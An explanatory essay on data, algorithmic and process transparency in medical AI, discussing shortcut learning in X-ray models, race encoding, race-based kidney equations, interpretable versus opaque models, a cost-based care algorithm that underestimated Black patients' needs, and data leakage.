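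A table of sources by diagnosis would have exposed this flaw, unlike a table of ages and sexes, because it would have shown that every infected patient came from one source and every uninfected patient from another. But fuller disclosure would not always be enough. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region and the same research team had published them. This dataset appeared much better, yet the models trained on it also did well on its images and badly on those from the first dataset.

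Testing in a new hospital can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there. Models could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a tool could rely on either feature and still pass an outside test.

Selecting images carefully helps to some extent. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each designed to detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell infected patients from uninfected ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It cannot rule out shortcuts that no one thought to test for.

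The problem has persisted since the pandemic models. *RoentMod* (2025) introduced a tool that adds signs of a disease to real chest X-rays, and its tests indicated that leading diagnostic models may still rely on shortcuts. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that shortcuts may be a bigger problem for models that learn from images and written reports together, because the images and reports can both reflect the practices of the same source.

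### Race in the image

A company's statement that race was not an input to its imaging tool is weak evidence that the tool does not use race. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) showed this by training models to predict patients' self-reported race from the pixels of medical images alone. Their chest X-rays came from three collections with more than 820,000 images in all. (The 2022 journal version is better known under the name of team member Gichoya.)

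They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In identifying race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do, the models achieved 0.95 to 0.99 on patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from a different one.

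Differences in body mass index or disease did not explain the models' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases with at most 0.61. Banerjee and colleagues also took a model trained only to find disease, kept everything except its last layer fixed, and trained a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, so the disease model already contained information about race.

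Later research has partly explained how race can be identified from medical images. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), earlier studies could identify race from just the number of pixels of each shade of gray, and the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam contributed substantially to the racial information in the image. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models relied mostly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin, and remained accurate after researchers removed the heart from the image.

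*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction in medical images largely to non-biological causes. For example, among images that a model confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients, certain tubes and implanted ports were more typical of the White group, which suggests differences in hospital practice. This shows that the two groups of images differ, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on those differences. Removing the devices from the images and measuring any loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

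Race is also harder to predict from some kinds of medical images. Chen and colleagues predicted it from tissue slides with an average AUC of only 0.66 across 25 organs, ranging from 0.53 for the pancreas to 0.79 for skin.

Hospitals need to know whether a diagnostic tool uses information about race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes evidence that such tools may use it very little. Models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much information on race as a model trained on everyday photographs, where race had no medical relevance.

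In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether six image models use information about race to identify diseases and other findings. Four of the models were trained on everyday pictures and two on medical images. Using 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital, they removed the part of each model's internal description of an image that a simple linear formula could use to predict race, then retrained the step that identifies findings. Before the removal, race could be predicted with an AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by only 0.0015 on average. Removing information about heart failure, which was harder to predict from the images, lowered the AUC for findings 12 times as much.

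Across nine models, the AUC for findings still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and the size of the gap was not related to how much a model depended on race. Kim and colleagues link the gap to differences in how common each finding is in each group. Their method also removes only simple traces of race, and a more flexible model could still recover race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91. A model can contain information about race, use it for diagnosis, or work worse for one racial group, and none of these implies the others. A composition table does not show whether any of them is true, so a hospital has to measure a tool's accuracy on its Black patients to learn whether it works equally well for them.

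### Tools built on general-purpose language models

Suppose the company adds to its alert a language model that searches nurses' notes for signs of infection, as the San Diego team did with COMPOSER. It rents the model from a large AI developer that does not publish its training data. The company can't fill in the table of eight subjects for this part of the tool, because it does not know whose writing the model learned from, how much of it was medical, or which countries and years it covered.

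The AI developer may not know all of this either. Gebru and colleagues point out that people who assemble data from websites often cannot find out the writers' demographics or ask for their consent. They suggest using facts about the group as a whole instead, as one could for emails from a single company, but there is no comparable list of the people who wrote the text on the whole internet.

Alderman and colleagues did not write their recommendations with these models in mind, but they believe most still apply. One especially useful recommendation is that developers who cannot supply the documentation for a dataset should say so, explain why, treat the gap as a risk and say how they will manage it. Developers who disclose that they do not know what text a model was trained on are being honest, but a committee should still count the gap against the tool.

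Without data transparency, nobody outside the AI developer can trace a bias to its source. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* attributes race-based inequities in language models to training data that represent demographic groups poorly. A hospital could discover such a bias by testing the tool, but it could not check whether the training data caused it or whether the next version had corrected the cause.

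Undisclosed training data also make test results harder to trust, because a model may have been trained on the test cases. Kim and colleagues kept three X-ray models whose training data overlapped with the test images out of their main analysis, and rejected two others that had been trained on reports from the same collection. They could do this only because they knew what data the models had been trained on.

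Language models now also help build datasets. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to extract the organ and diagnosis for each sample from the pathology reports. They name the model and describe its task, the kind of disclosure Alderman and colleagues want for algorithm-generated labels. To rely on those labels, a reader would also need to know how often they agreed with a pathologist's reading.

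The company can still name the language model and its version, describe any medical text it used for further training, list the reference documents the tool consults, and describe the notes on which it tested the tool. The hospital can test the tool on its own recent notes. If staff wrote those notes after the model's training ended, the training data cannot include them. Such a test measures how well the tool works at that hospital, but does not replace the missing account of the training data.

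### Patient privacy

The most serious objection to full data transparency is that the data describe real people, who mostly came to a hospital for treatment, not to help build software. Removing their names may not protect them. A table listing a 94-year-old woman with a rare blood disease at a named small hospital could identify her to anyone in the town. Images have become harder to anonymize now that models can predict race from them. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes this as a new challenge for people who prepare scans for sharing.

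Disclosure can also harm people who cannot be identified. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* reports concerns that anonymous data can expose a community to stigma or discrimination, including members who never took part in the research. Alderman and colleagues give the example of recording sexual orientation in a country that imprisons or executes gay people.

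Privacy fears can also make the data less representative. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites a survey in which 64 percent of patients from racial and ethnic minorities were comfortable with their medical data being used to train AI, while about a third were not or were unsure. Communities with good reason to distrust medical research are often already underrepresented in datasets, and careless disclosure could discourage more of their members from sharing data.

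These are strong reasons not to publish patients' records, but most of the eight subjects do not require it. The names of the hospitals, the dates, the equipment, the exclusion rules, the labelling rule and the ethics approval identify no patient. Chen and colleagues, for example, state that an ethics board approved their study and waived consent. A company that withholds such facts is more likely to be protecting itself than patients. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can reveal proprietary information or create legal risk for the company, but these concerns deserve an argument separate from patient privacy.

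The usual way to protect privacy when reporting composition and missing values is to publish totals instead of individual records, as Alderman and colleagues recommend where records could identify or endanger someone. But small counts are the most likely to identify people, and they belong to the groups a buyer most needs to know about. If the company hides every count below 10, a group with 20 cases of sepsis spread over 12 hospitals might disappear from every hospital's table. Merging small groups into "other" also protects patients, but it hides the groups just as much. Combining the hospitals' counts is better because it preserves the group's total of 20 while hiding where each patient was treated.

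Totals also require readers to trust the company. Controlled access lets outsiders check the data without making the records public. The Boston X-rays are available to researchers who obtain credentials and sign a data use agreement, which is how Kim and colleagues in South Korea could examine them. Such access carries some risk because it relies on researchers honoring the agreement, but much less than open publication does.

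## Algorithmic transparency: structure and assumptions

A buyer needs algorithmic transparency to know what the sepsis model does with a patient's pulse or lactate, because the buyer could not learn this even from complete knowledge of the records from the 12 hospitals. A company can provide this transparency in steps, each adding to the one before.

| What the company discloses | What it might supply | What a reader can do with it |
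|---|---|---|
| The type of model | A statement that the model consists of small decision trees | Look up the usual weaknesses of such models |
| The inputs | A list of all 66 items the model uses | Notice items that the hospital records differently, or that partly repeat what doctors have already concluded, such as an order for antibiotics |
| The formula | Every number in the model and the way they combine | Recalculate a score, and see how much each input counts |
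| The code and weights | Files that run the model (weights are the parameters of a neural network) | Test the model on any patient, change one item and compare the scores, or study the model's internal workings |

For a simple model, the published formula reveals nearly everything. The code adds practical details, such as which of the day's pulse readings the software uses.

Partial disclosure of an algorithm can mislead readers. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker published the inputs and the general form of the formula, but replaced every weight with the letter "w". According to the documentation, the score changes linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked this against records from Broward County, Florida. They plotted the lowest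 scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, and found a curve that was steepest among the young.

The news organization ProPublica had concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, using an analysis that assumed a linear relationship. Rudin and colleagues argue that this assumption invalidates the conclusion. Their own reconstruction also depends on assumptions, because they could not see many of the questionnaire answers behind the scores, so only the company that makes COMPAS can say who is right.

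### A formula worked by hand

Suppose the company replaced its decision trees with this invented formula and published it:

log-odds = −5 + 0.04 × age + 1.2 if lactate is high + 0.8 if heart rate is high

The odds of sepsis are the chance that the patient has it divided by the chance that the patient does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The model adds up the contributions and converts the total into a risk:

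risk = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−log-odds))

For a 70-year-old with high lactate and a fast heart rate, the total is −5 + 2.8 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a risk of 45 percent. With normal lactate, the total falls to −1.4 and the risk to 20 percent. If the heart rate is also normal, the risk is 10 percent.

A clinician might also question several of the formula's assumptions. High lactate raises the odds as much as 30 additional years of age would, multiplying them by 3.3 whether the patient is 25 or 90. A result barely over the limit counts as much as one far above it. If nobody has measured lactate, the formula adds nothing, just as it would for a normal result.

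Clinicians can also adjust the result for facts the model lacks. Cynthia Rudin (2018) stresses this advantage in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Suppose the 70-year-old has high lactate and a normal heart rate, but takes a drug that slows the heart. The formula gives a risk of 27 percent. A doctor who thinks the drug is hiding a fast heart rate can add the 0.8 for a fast heart rate and get 45 percent. If the formula were secret, the doctor would have to guess how much to add.

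A reader who can follow the arithmetic still needs performance results to find out whether 45 percent of such patients have sepsis, because the company could have invented all four numbers.

A neural network is also made of multiplications and additions, but its weights are much harder to interpret. In the formula above, 1.2 is the contribution of high lactate. In a network, each input affects many intermediate values, which affect many others, so a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Someone with all of a network's several million weights could in principle recalculate a high score by hand without learning why it was high.

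Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely proprietary. Publishing a proprietary model would make it understandable if it were a simple formula, as Rudin suspects COMPAS is, but not if it were a large neural network.

### The race multiplier in kidney equations

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead, from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For years the two most common equations, MDRD and CKD-EPI, also included whether the patient was Black. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, this raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2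 percent in MDRD and 15.9 percent in CKD-EPI.

Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, but only one is Black. If MDRD gives the patient who is not Black an estimate of 18, it gives the Black patient 21.8. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower, so only the patient who is not Black would qualify. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

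The multiplier came from the finding that Black participants had higher average creatinine levels, and from researchers' assumption, described in *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice*, that muscle mass explained the difference. The equations also assumed that everyone is either Black or not. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes concerns about applying them to people who identify as multiracial.

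Anyone who read the equations could see the multiplier, yet it stayed in use for more than two decades, according to Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024) in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Publishing the equations made criticism possible, but they changed only after clinicians and communities campaigned for it. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which considered 26 approaches. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force judged them on six criteria, including their agreement with directly measured kidney function and their consequences for care. In 2021 it recommended a new version of CKD-EPI without race.

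*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that deleting only the multiplier makes the estimates for Black adults too low. The developers of the new equation therefore removed it and also revised the numbers for age, sex and creatinine. The numbers in a formula are chosen to work together, so changing one can mean the others need to change too.

The change still has opponents. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same directly measured kidney function. Williams also cites a projection that the new equation would remove the chronic kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. The European federation for laboratory medicine also opposes the change, according to *Urological impact of race-free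 estimated glomerular filtration rate equations*. In the United States, however, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

Because the multiplier was visible, both sides could argue about a particular number and calculate its effects. Deciding which side was right takes direct measurements of kidney function and a judgment about which errors do more harm, neither of which the equation provides.

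### The pneumonia model and asthma

The other well-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods produced readable rules, and according to one rule, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

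Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the records, because they usually went straight to intensive care and treatment there was so effective. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent later patients with asthma home without that treatment. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since asthma would have predicted survival in those patients too.

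Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which produces formulas like the invented one above. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a network, but the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct that rule, but worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody knew about, such as that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma was protective but let them change the number for asthma in the formula.

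Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a generalized additive model. Like the sepsis formula, this kind of model adds up contributions from its inputs, but each input can have a curve instead of a single number, and the reader can see each curve on a graph. Their version also included ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer.

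The asthma effect appeared again, and the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct such a term by removing it or redrawing its curve. The graph for heart rate showed that the records contained no values between 40 and 120. For 91 percent of patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, apparently because the dataset used zero for "normal" or "not measured".

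These graphs show correlations, as Caruana and colleagues warn, and the curves can change when developers add or remove other inputs. An expert who redraws a curve therefore needs medical evidence from other sources. Readers will also notice only the mistakes that look medically strange. Asthma stood out because doctors know it is dangerous for patients with pneumonia, but a wrong number for sodium might have gone unnoticed.

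### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

If readable models let people catch such mistakes, hospitals might do best to use only readable models. Rudin makes this case for high-stakes decisions in general, and the argument has four premises:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to know how a model works, so that they can find its errors and combine its score with other facts.
2. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot reliably tell them. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model, and if it does not, it is sometimes wrong.
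3. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.
4. For most of these decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.

Rudin concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no company should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Simpler models also leave less room for data-entry errors, because staff have fewer items to enter. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, and if 1 percent of entries are wrong, 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their data.

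The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a hospital might reasonably choose an opaque model if it saved more lives. The evidence for this premise is good when the data are structured, meaning a table of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure. In Broward County, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition to predict who would default on credit, interpretable models did as well as opaque ones.

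The additive models of Caruana and colleagues also performed well on medical data. On a pneumonia dataset, the best one had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, the method behind Epic's sepsis model. For predicting hospital readmission within 30 days, the AUCs were 0.783 and 0.784. But on that pneumonia dataset, neural networks had originally beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues did not test additive models on the dataset with the gap of 0.09, where matching the networks would have been more impressive.

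The readmission model's interpretability is also debatable, since it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues reply that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. That is still far more than the five to nine items that Rudin says a person can keep in mind at once.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. When data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group of good models (the "Rashomon set"), the more likely it is to include a simple one. A simple model is not guaranteed to exist, however, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert work.

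Later writers disagree about how far the premise extends. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* calls the superiority of opaque models a myth. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially in small datasets, while neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. It adds that boosted trees usually outperform neural networks on tabular data. An interpretable model for a sepsis alert therefore has to match boosted trees.

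The premise is weakest for images and free text. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, and points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with typical examples. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, but Rudin's illustration is a picture of a sparrow, and a radiologist may find it much harder to match parts of a scan to typical tumors.

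Seymour, in the same year, gave up on transparent algorithms. Seymour and Rudin both accept that nobody can read a huge network, but they disagree about whether anyone needs to use one. For tables of vital signs and laboratory results, the evidence favors Rudin, and a hospital has no reason to assume that an accurate model must be opaque. For scans and clinical notes, Seymour's pessimism about reading the algorithm is easier to defend.

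Rudin also makes the weaker proposal that companies selling opaque models should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. This would be more workable than a ban that applies only when performance is equal, because a company could escape the ban by finding a trivial advantage. If the sepsis company reported an AUC of 0.85 for its trees and 0.84 for an additive model, a hospital committee could decide whether the difference justified using a model nobody can read.

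### Looking inside medical models

Since 2025, researchers have begun to study the internal workings of large medical models by experiment, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. As a model processes a note or a scan, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognizable concepts, then change the numbers to see whether the output changes.

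In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the language model OLMo almost always wrote about a woman when asked to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis. They took the internal numbers the model produced for the sentence "The patient is Male", amplified them and inserted them at one point in the network. The model then described every patient as male. Information about race was spread more widely through the network and was harder to change. The researchers described their work as the first to apply such methods to language models in health care.

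A common tool for this work is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the intermediate numbers into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used one to examine Google's Gemma 2 models as they processed hospital discharge summaries. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

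Ahsan and Wallace then asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening this feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, while the models' written reasoning never mentioned race. These figures show that the feature can affect the answer, but they don't measure everyday bias, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly because of how many "yes" answers it produced. In more realistic tasks, switching off the features related to race made little difference. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in most of these tasks.

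Feature names can also be unreliable. A public database labeled one Gemma feature as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the discharge summaries the feature responded to heart valve replacements.

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to medical images. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) found that they produced more interpretable features than the original internal numbers of a chest X-ray model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans and reported that ten features recovered up to 87.8 percent of a model's performance at recognizing anatomy. The full model's AUC was 0.907, so the ten features achieved about 0.80 at best, and random guessing would recover 55 percent by the same measure. One AI model named the features and another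 checked the names, without any clinicians, and the scans showed only normal anatomy.

This research is at an early stage. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) calls such work in biomedicine underexplored. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) finds that language models differ in how they represent race and ethnicity, so results from one model may not apply to another. The research can still help diagnose particular faults. *PSF-Med* (2026), for example, uses internal features of MedGemma, a medical model with published weights, to investigate why rewording a question can reverse the model's answer.

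All these experiments require access to the model's internal numbers. Published weights may be unreadable, but outsiders cannot do this research without them. Ahsan and colleagues studied OLMo because they could not look inside GPT-4, the model Epic had built into its health record software.

### Trade secrets

Companies object to publishing formulas and weights mainly because competitors could copy them. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable to protect investments like the years of research behind COMPAS, so that companies will keep making them. Rudin also concedes that a transparency rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

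Simple models are the hardest to keep secret. Anyone who knew the form of the invented sepsis formula could work out all four of its numbers from its risk estimates for four well-chosen patients. As Rudin points out, this gives companies a reason to make their models more complicated than necessary. Secrecy can therefore make a model harder to understand even for people allowed to see it.

Secrecy also hides mistakes from the people they harm. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model used by Google rated the air as good while residents found ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why. Rudin observes that the companies that profit from such models are not necessarily responsible for individual errors, although the model's developer might never have built it if forced to publish it.

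One remedy is to pay for a model once and then release it to the public. Physicians have developed hundreds of the simple scoring systems used throughout medicine, so not every useful tool needs to be secret. It is less clear who would pay for a large imaging model on these terms.

The objection is much weaker against the lower degrees of disclosure. COMPAS's maker disclosed the tool's inputs and stayed in business, and a list of the 66 items in Epic's model would not let a competitor rebuild it. A company can also disclose important assumptions, such as how its model treats missing lactate results, without revealing the weights. It can offer regulators and hospitals that buy the tool confidential access to the formula or weights. That protects the company's investment but limits the number of critics. The people who challenged the kidney equations included clinicians and community groups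 with no special access, who could do so because the multiplier had been published.

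## Process transparency: development steps and human choices

Process transparency covers the decisions developers make in getting from the data to the formula. Publishing the data and the formula would still leave those decisions out. Two teams that made different decisions could start with the same records from 12 hospitals, both use boosted trees, and end up with sepsis alerts that flag different patients.

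### From the question to the threshold

The company first has to decide what to predict. An alert could predict which patients will develop sepsis, which will get worse for any reason, or which would benefit from earlier antibiotics. The last prediction is the most useful to a doctor and the hardest to make, because no record shows how the same patient would have fared under different treatment. Developers often predict who will become ill and assume that those patients would benefit most from treatment.

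The label records whether a patient has sepsis in a form that a program can look up. Established definitions of sepsis differ and yield different numbers of cases, so a company's choice of definition changes which patients the model learns to flag.

Exclusions can matter just as much. Suppose the company drops stays shorter than 24 hours because they contain few measurements. This removes patients who died within hours of arriving, so the model is trained mostly on illness that progresses more slowly. If the company applies the same rule to its test patients, the test will not measure how the alert performs on the fastest cases.

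When people label the data, developers have to decide how to settle disagreements. Suppose three radiologists read 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All three see it in 80 images, two of them in 40, only one in 60, and none in the other 820. Requiring unanimity gives 80 positive images, a majority vote gives 120, and counting any single vote gives 180. A tool trained under the last rule will tend to report pneumonia much more readily than one trained under the first. Developers could also discard the 100 disputed images, but if they removed disputed images from the test set too, the tool would be tested only on the easy cases and look better than it is.

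The company must also decide how to handle missing data. It could treat an unmeasured lactate as normal, as the invented formula did. If it instead records "not measured" as a separate value, the model can learn that doctors order lactate for patients who worry them. That can improve prediction, but the score then partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends testing such models at the stage when staff will use them, before there are signs that clinicians have already recognized the problem.

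After choosing boosted trees, developers still decide how many trees to use and how deep they can grow, then pick one model from many. Even identical settings can produce models that behave differently. The model with the highest AUC may not catch the most sepsis cases at a tolerable number of alerts, so the developers' selection criterion affects which model the hospital gets.

Trying many versions can also inflate the result. Suppose 20 versions all have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured AUC with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.84 on average. The real inflation would be smaller when versions are tested on the same patients, because their errors tend to be correlated. Still, a reader who sees only the best score cannot tell how much of it is due to chance.

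The threshold depends on how many false alerts the hospital will accept for each true one. If a true alert does *R* times as much good as a false alert does harm, and the score is an accurate risk *p*, alerting is worthwhile when *pR* exceeds 1 − *p*, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). A hospital that would accept nine false alerts for each true one should alert at a risk of 10 percent, and a hospital that would accept 19 should alert at 5 percent. These hospitals use the same model but need different thresholds because they value a nurse's time differently.

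Development continues after launch. The company may retrain the model on newer records or replace an input when a laboratory changes its equipment. The product often keeps its name after these changes, so a result from testing the model means little without the model's version and the date.

### Language-model tools

A company that rents a language model to search nurses' notes also makes its own choices. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as notes paired with the answers the company wants. If every example answer names a diagnosis, the model will rarely reply that the notes are inconclusive.

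Developers also train language models with human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Raters who prefer short, confident summaries can teach a model to leave out doubts. The company, or the supplier if it did this training, should say who the raters were, what guidance they had, and how it handled their disagreements.

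Standing instructions are text that the software sends to the model with every request. The instructions "list any sign of infection" and "list signs of infection that a doctor has confirmed" would produce different results from the same notes. An employee can change this wording in a minute without retraining the model, and the supplier can replace the model behind the service. A hospital therefore needs the exact wording, the model version, the date of each change and the results of tests repeated afterward.

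### A program that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example of a harmful label comes from a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's use at a large academic hospital. The program there automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration.

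The program used each patient's insurance claims from one year, without race as an input, to predict total medical spending in the next. Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their health records and compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

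The program looked fair when judged by how well it predicted spending, the label it was trained on. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this difference in cost, a program that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

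The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation. At the start, 17.7 percent of the patients above the 97th percentile were Black. The researchers compared the White patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and gave the Black patient the place if he or she had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill, by which point 46.5 percent of the selected patients were Black. Weiner and colleagues describe this as an increase in care for Black patients, but the percentages are shares of the selected group, and no retrained model reached 46.5 percent.

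The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21 percent when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-condition model was somewhat worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent under the cost model.

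Doctors who saw the original scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the expected share would have been 18.3 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

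### Whether disclosure would have revealed the bias

Disclosing the label would probably not have been enough, because it was already public knowledge that the program predicted cost. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone could have connected these facts, yet companies, nonprofit hospitals and government agencies kept building programs that predicted cost.

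A fuller record might have helped by explaining why the company chose cost and what alternatives it had considered. A critic could then have asked whether spending reflects need equally well in every group. But the record could not have shown the size of the bias, which the researchers found only by comparing scores with patients' health. Ordinary performance results would not have shown it either if the company had evaluated the algorithm only against cost.

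Knowing the label let researchers find the cause of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers who lack a program's training data and the label it predicts can only guess why it produces a disparity. If the label had been secret, they could have found that Black patients were sicker than White patients at every score without knowing what the manufacturer should change.

### Data leakage

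Data leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it will not have when it is used. Suppose the company's training table lists every antibiotic given during a hospital stay. If a patient develops sepsis on Tuesday and receives antibiotics on Wednesday, the model learns to associate antibiotics with sepsis. But when the model is used on a ward on Tuesday morning, the patient's record does not yet include Wednesday's antibiotics.

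*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an error that developers found in their own model, which used the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient would die. An audit found that the inputs to an earlier version included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until it ends. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input gave the model a clue it would not have in real use. The team removed the input and replaced all its earlier results.

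The usual test on patients held back from training does not catch this fault, because their records contain the same clue. *bioLeak* (2026) warns that billing codes, procedures and drugs that follow a diagnosis can cause leakage even when developers have separated training and test patients well. The review *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that reported accuracy rose with the severity of leakage. Some of the models used creatinine or the estimated filtration rate as inputs, although doctors use these measurements to diagnose chronic kidney disease.

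A list of inputs can also fail to reveal leakage. "Length of stay" is acceptable if it means the hours so far, but not if it means the total. To tell which, a reviewer needs to know when each value became available and how the developers cut off the data at the time of prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends reconstructing and freezing the information that was visible at that moment.

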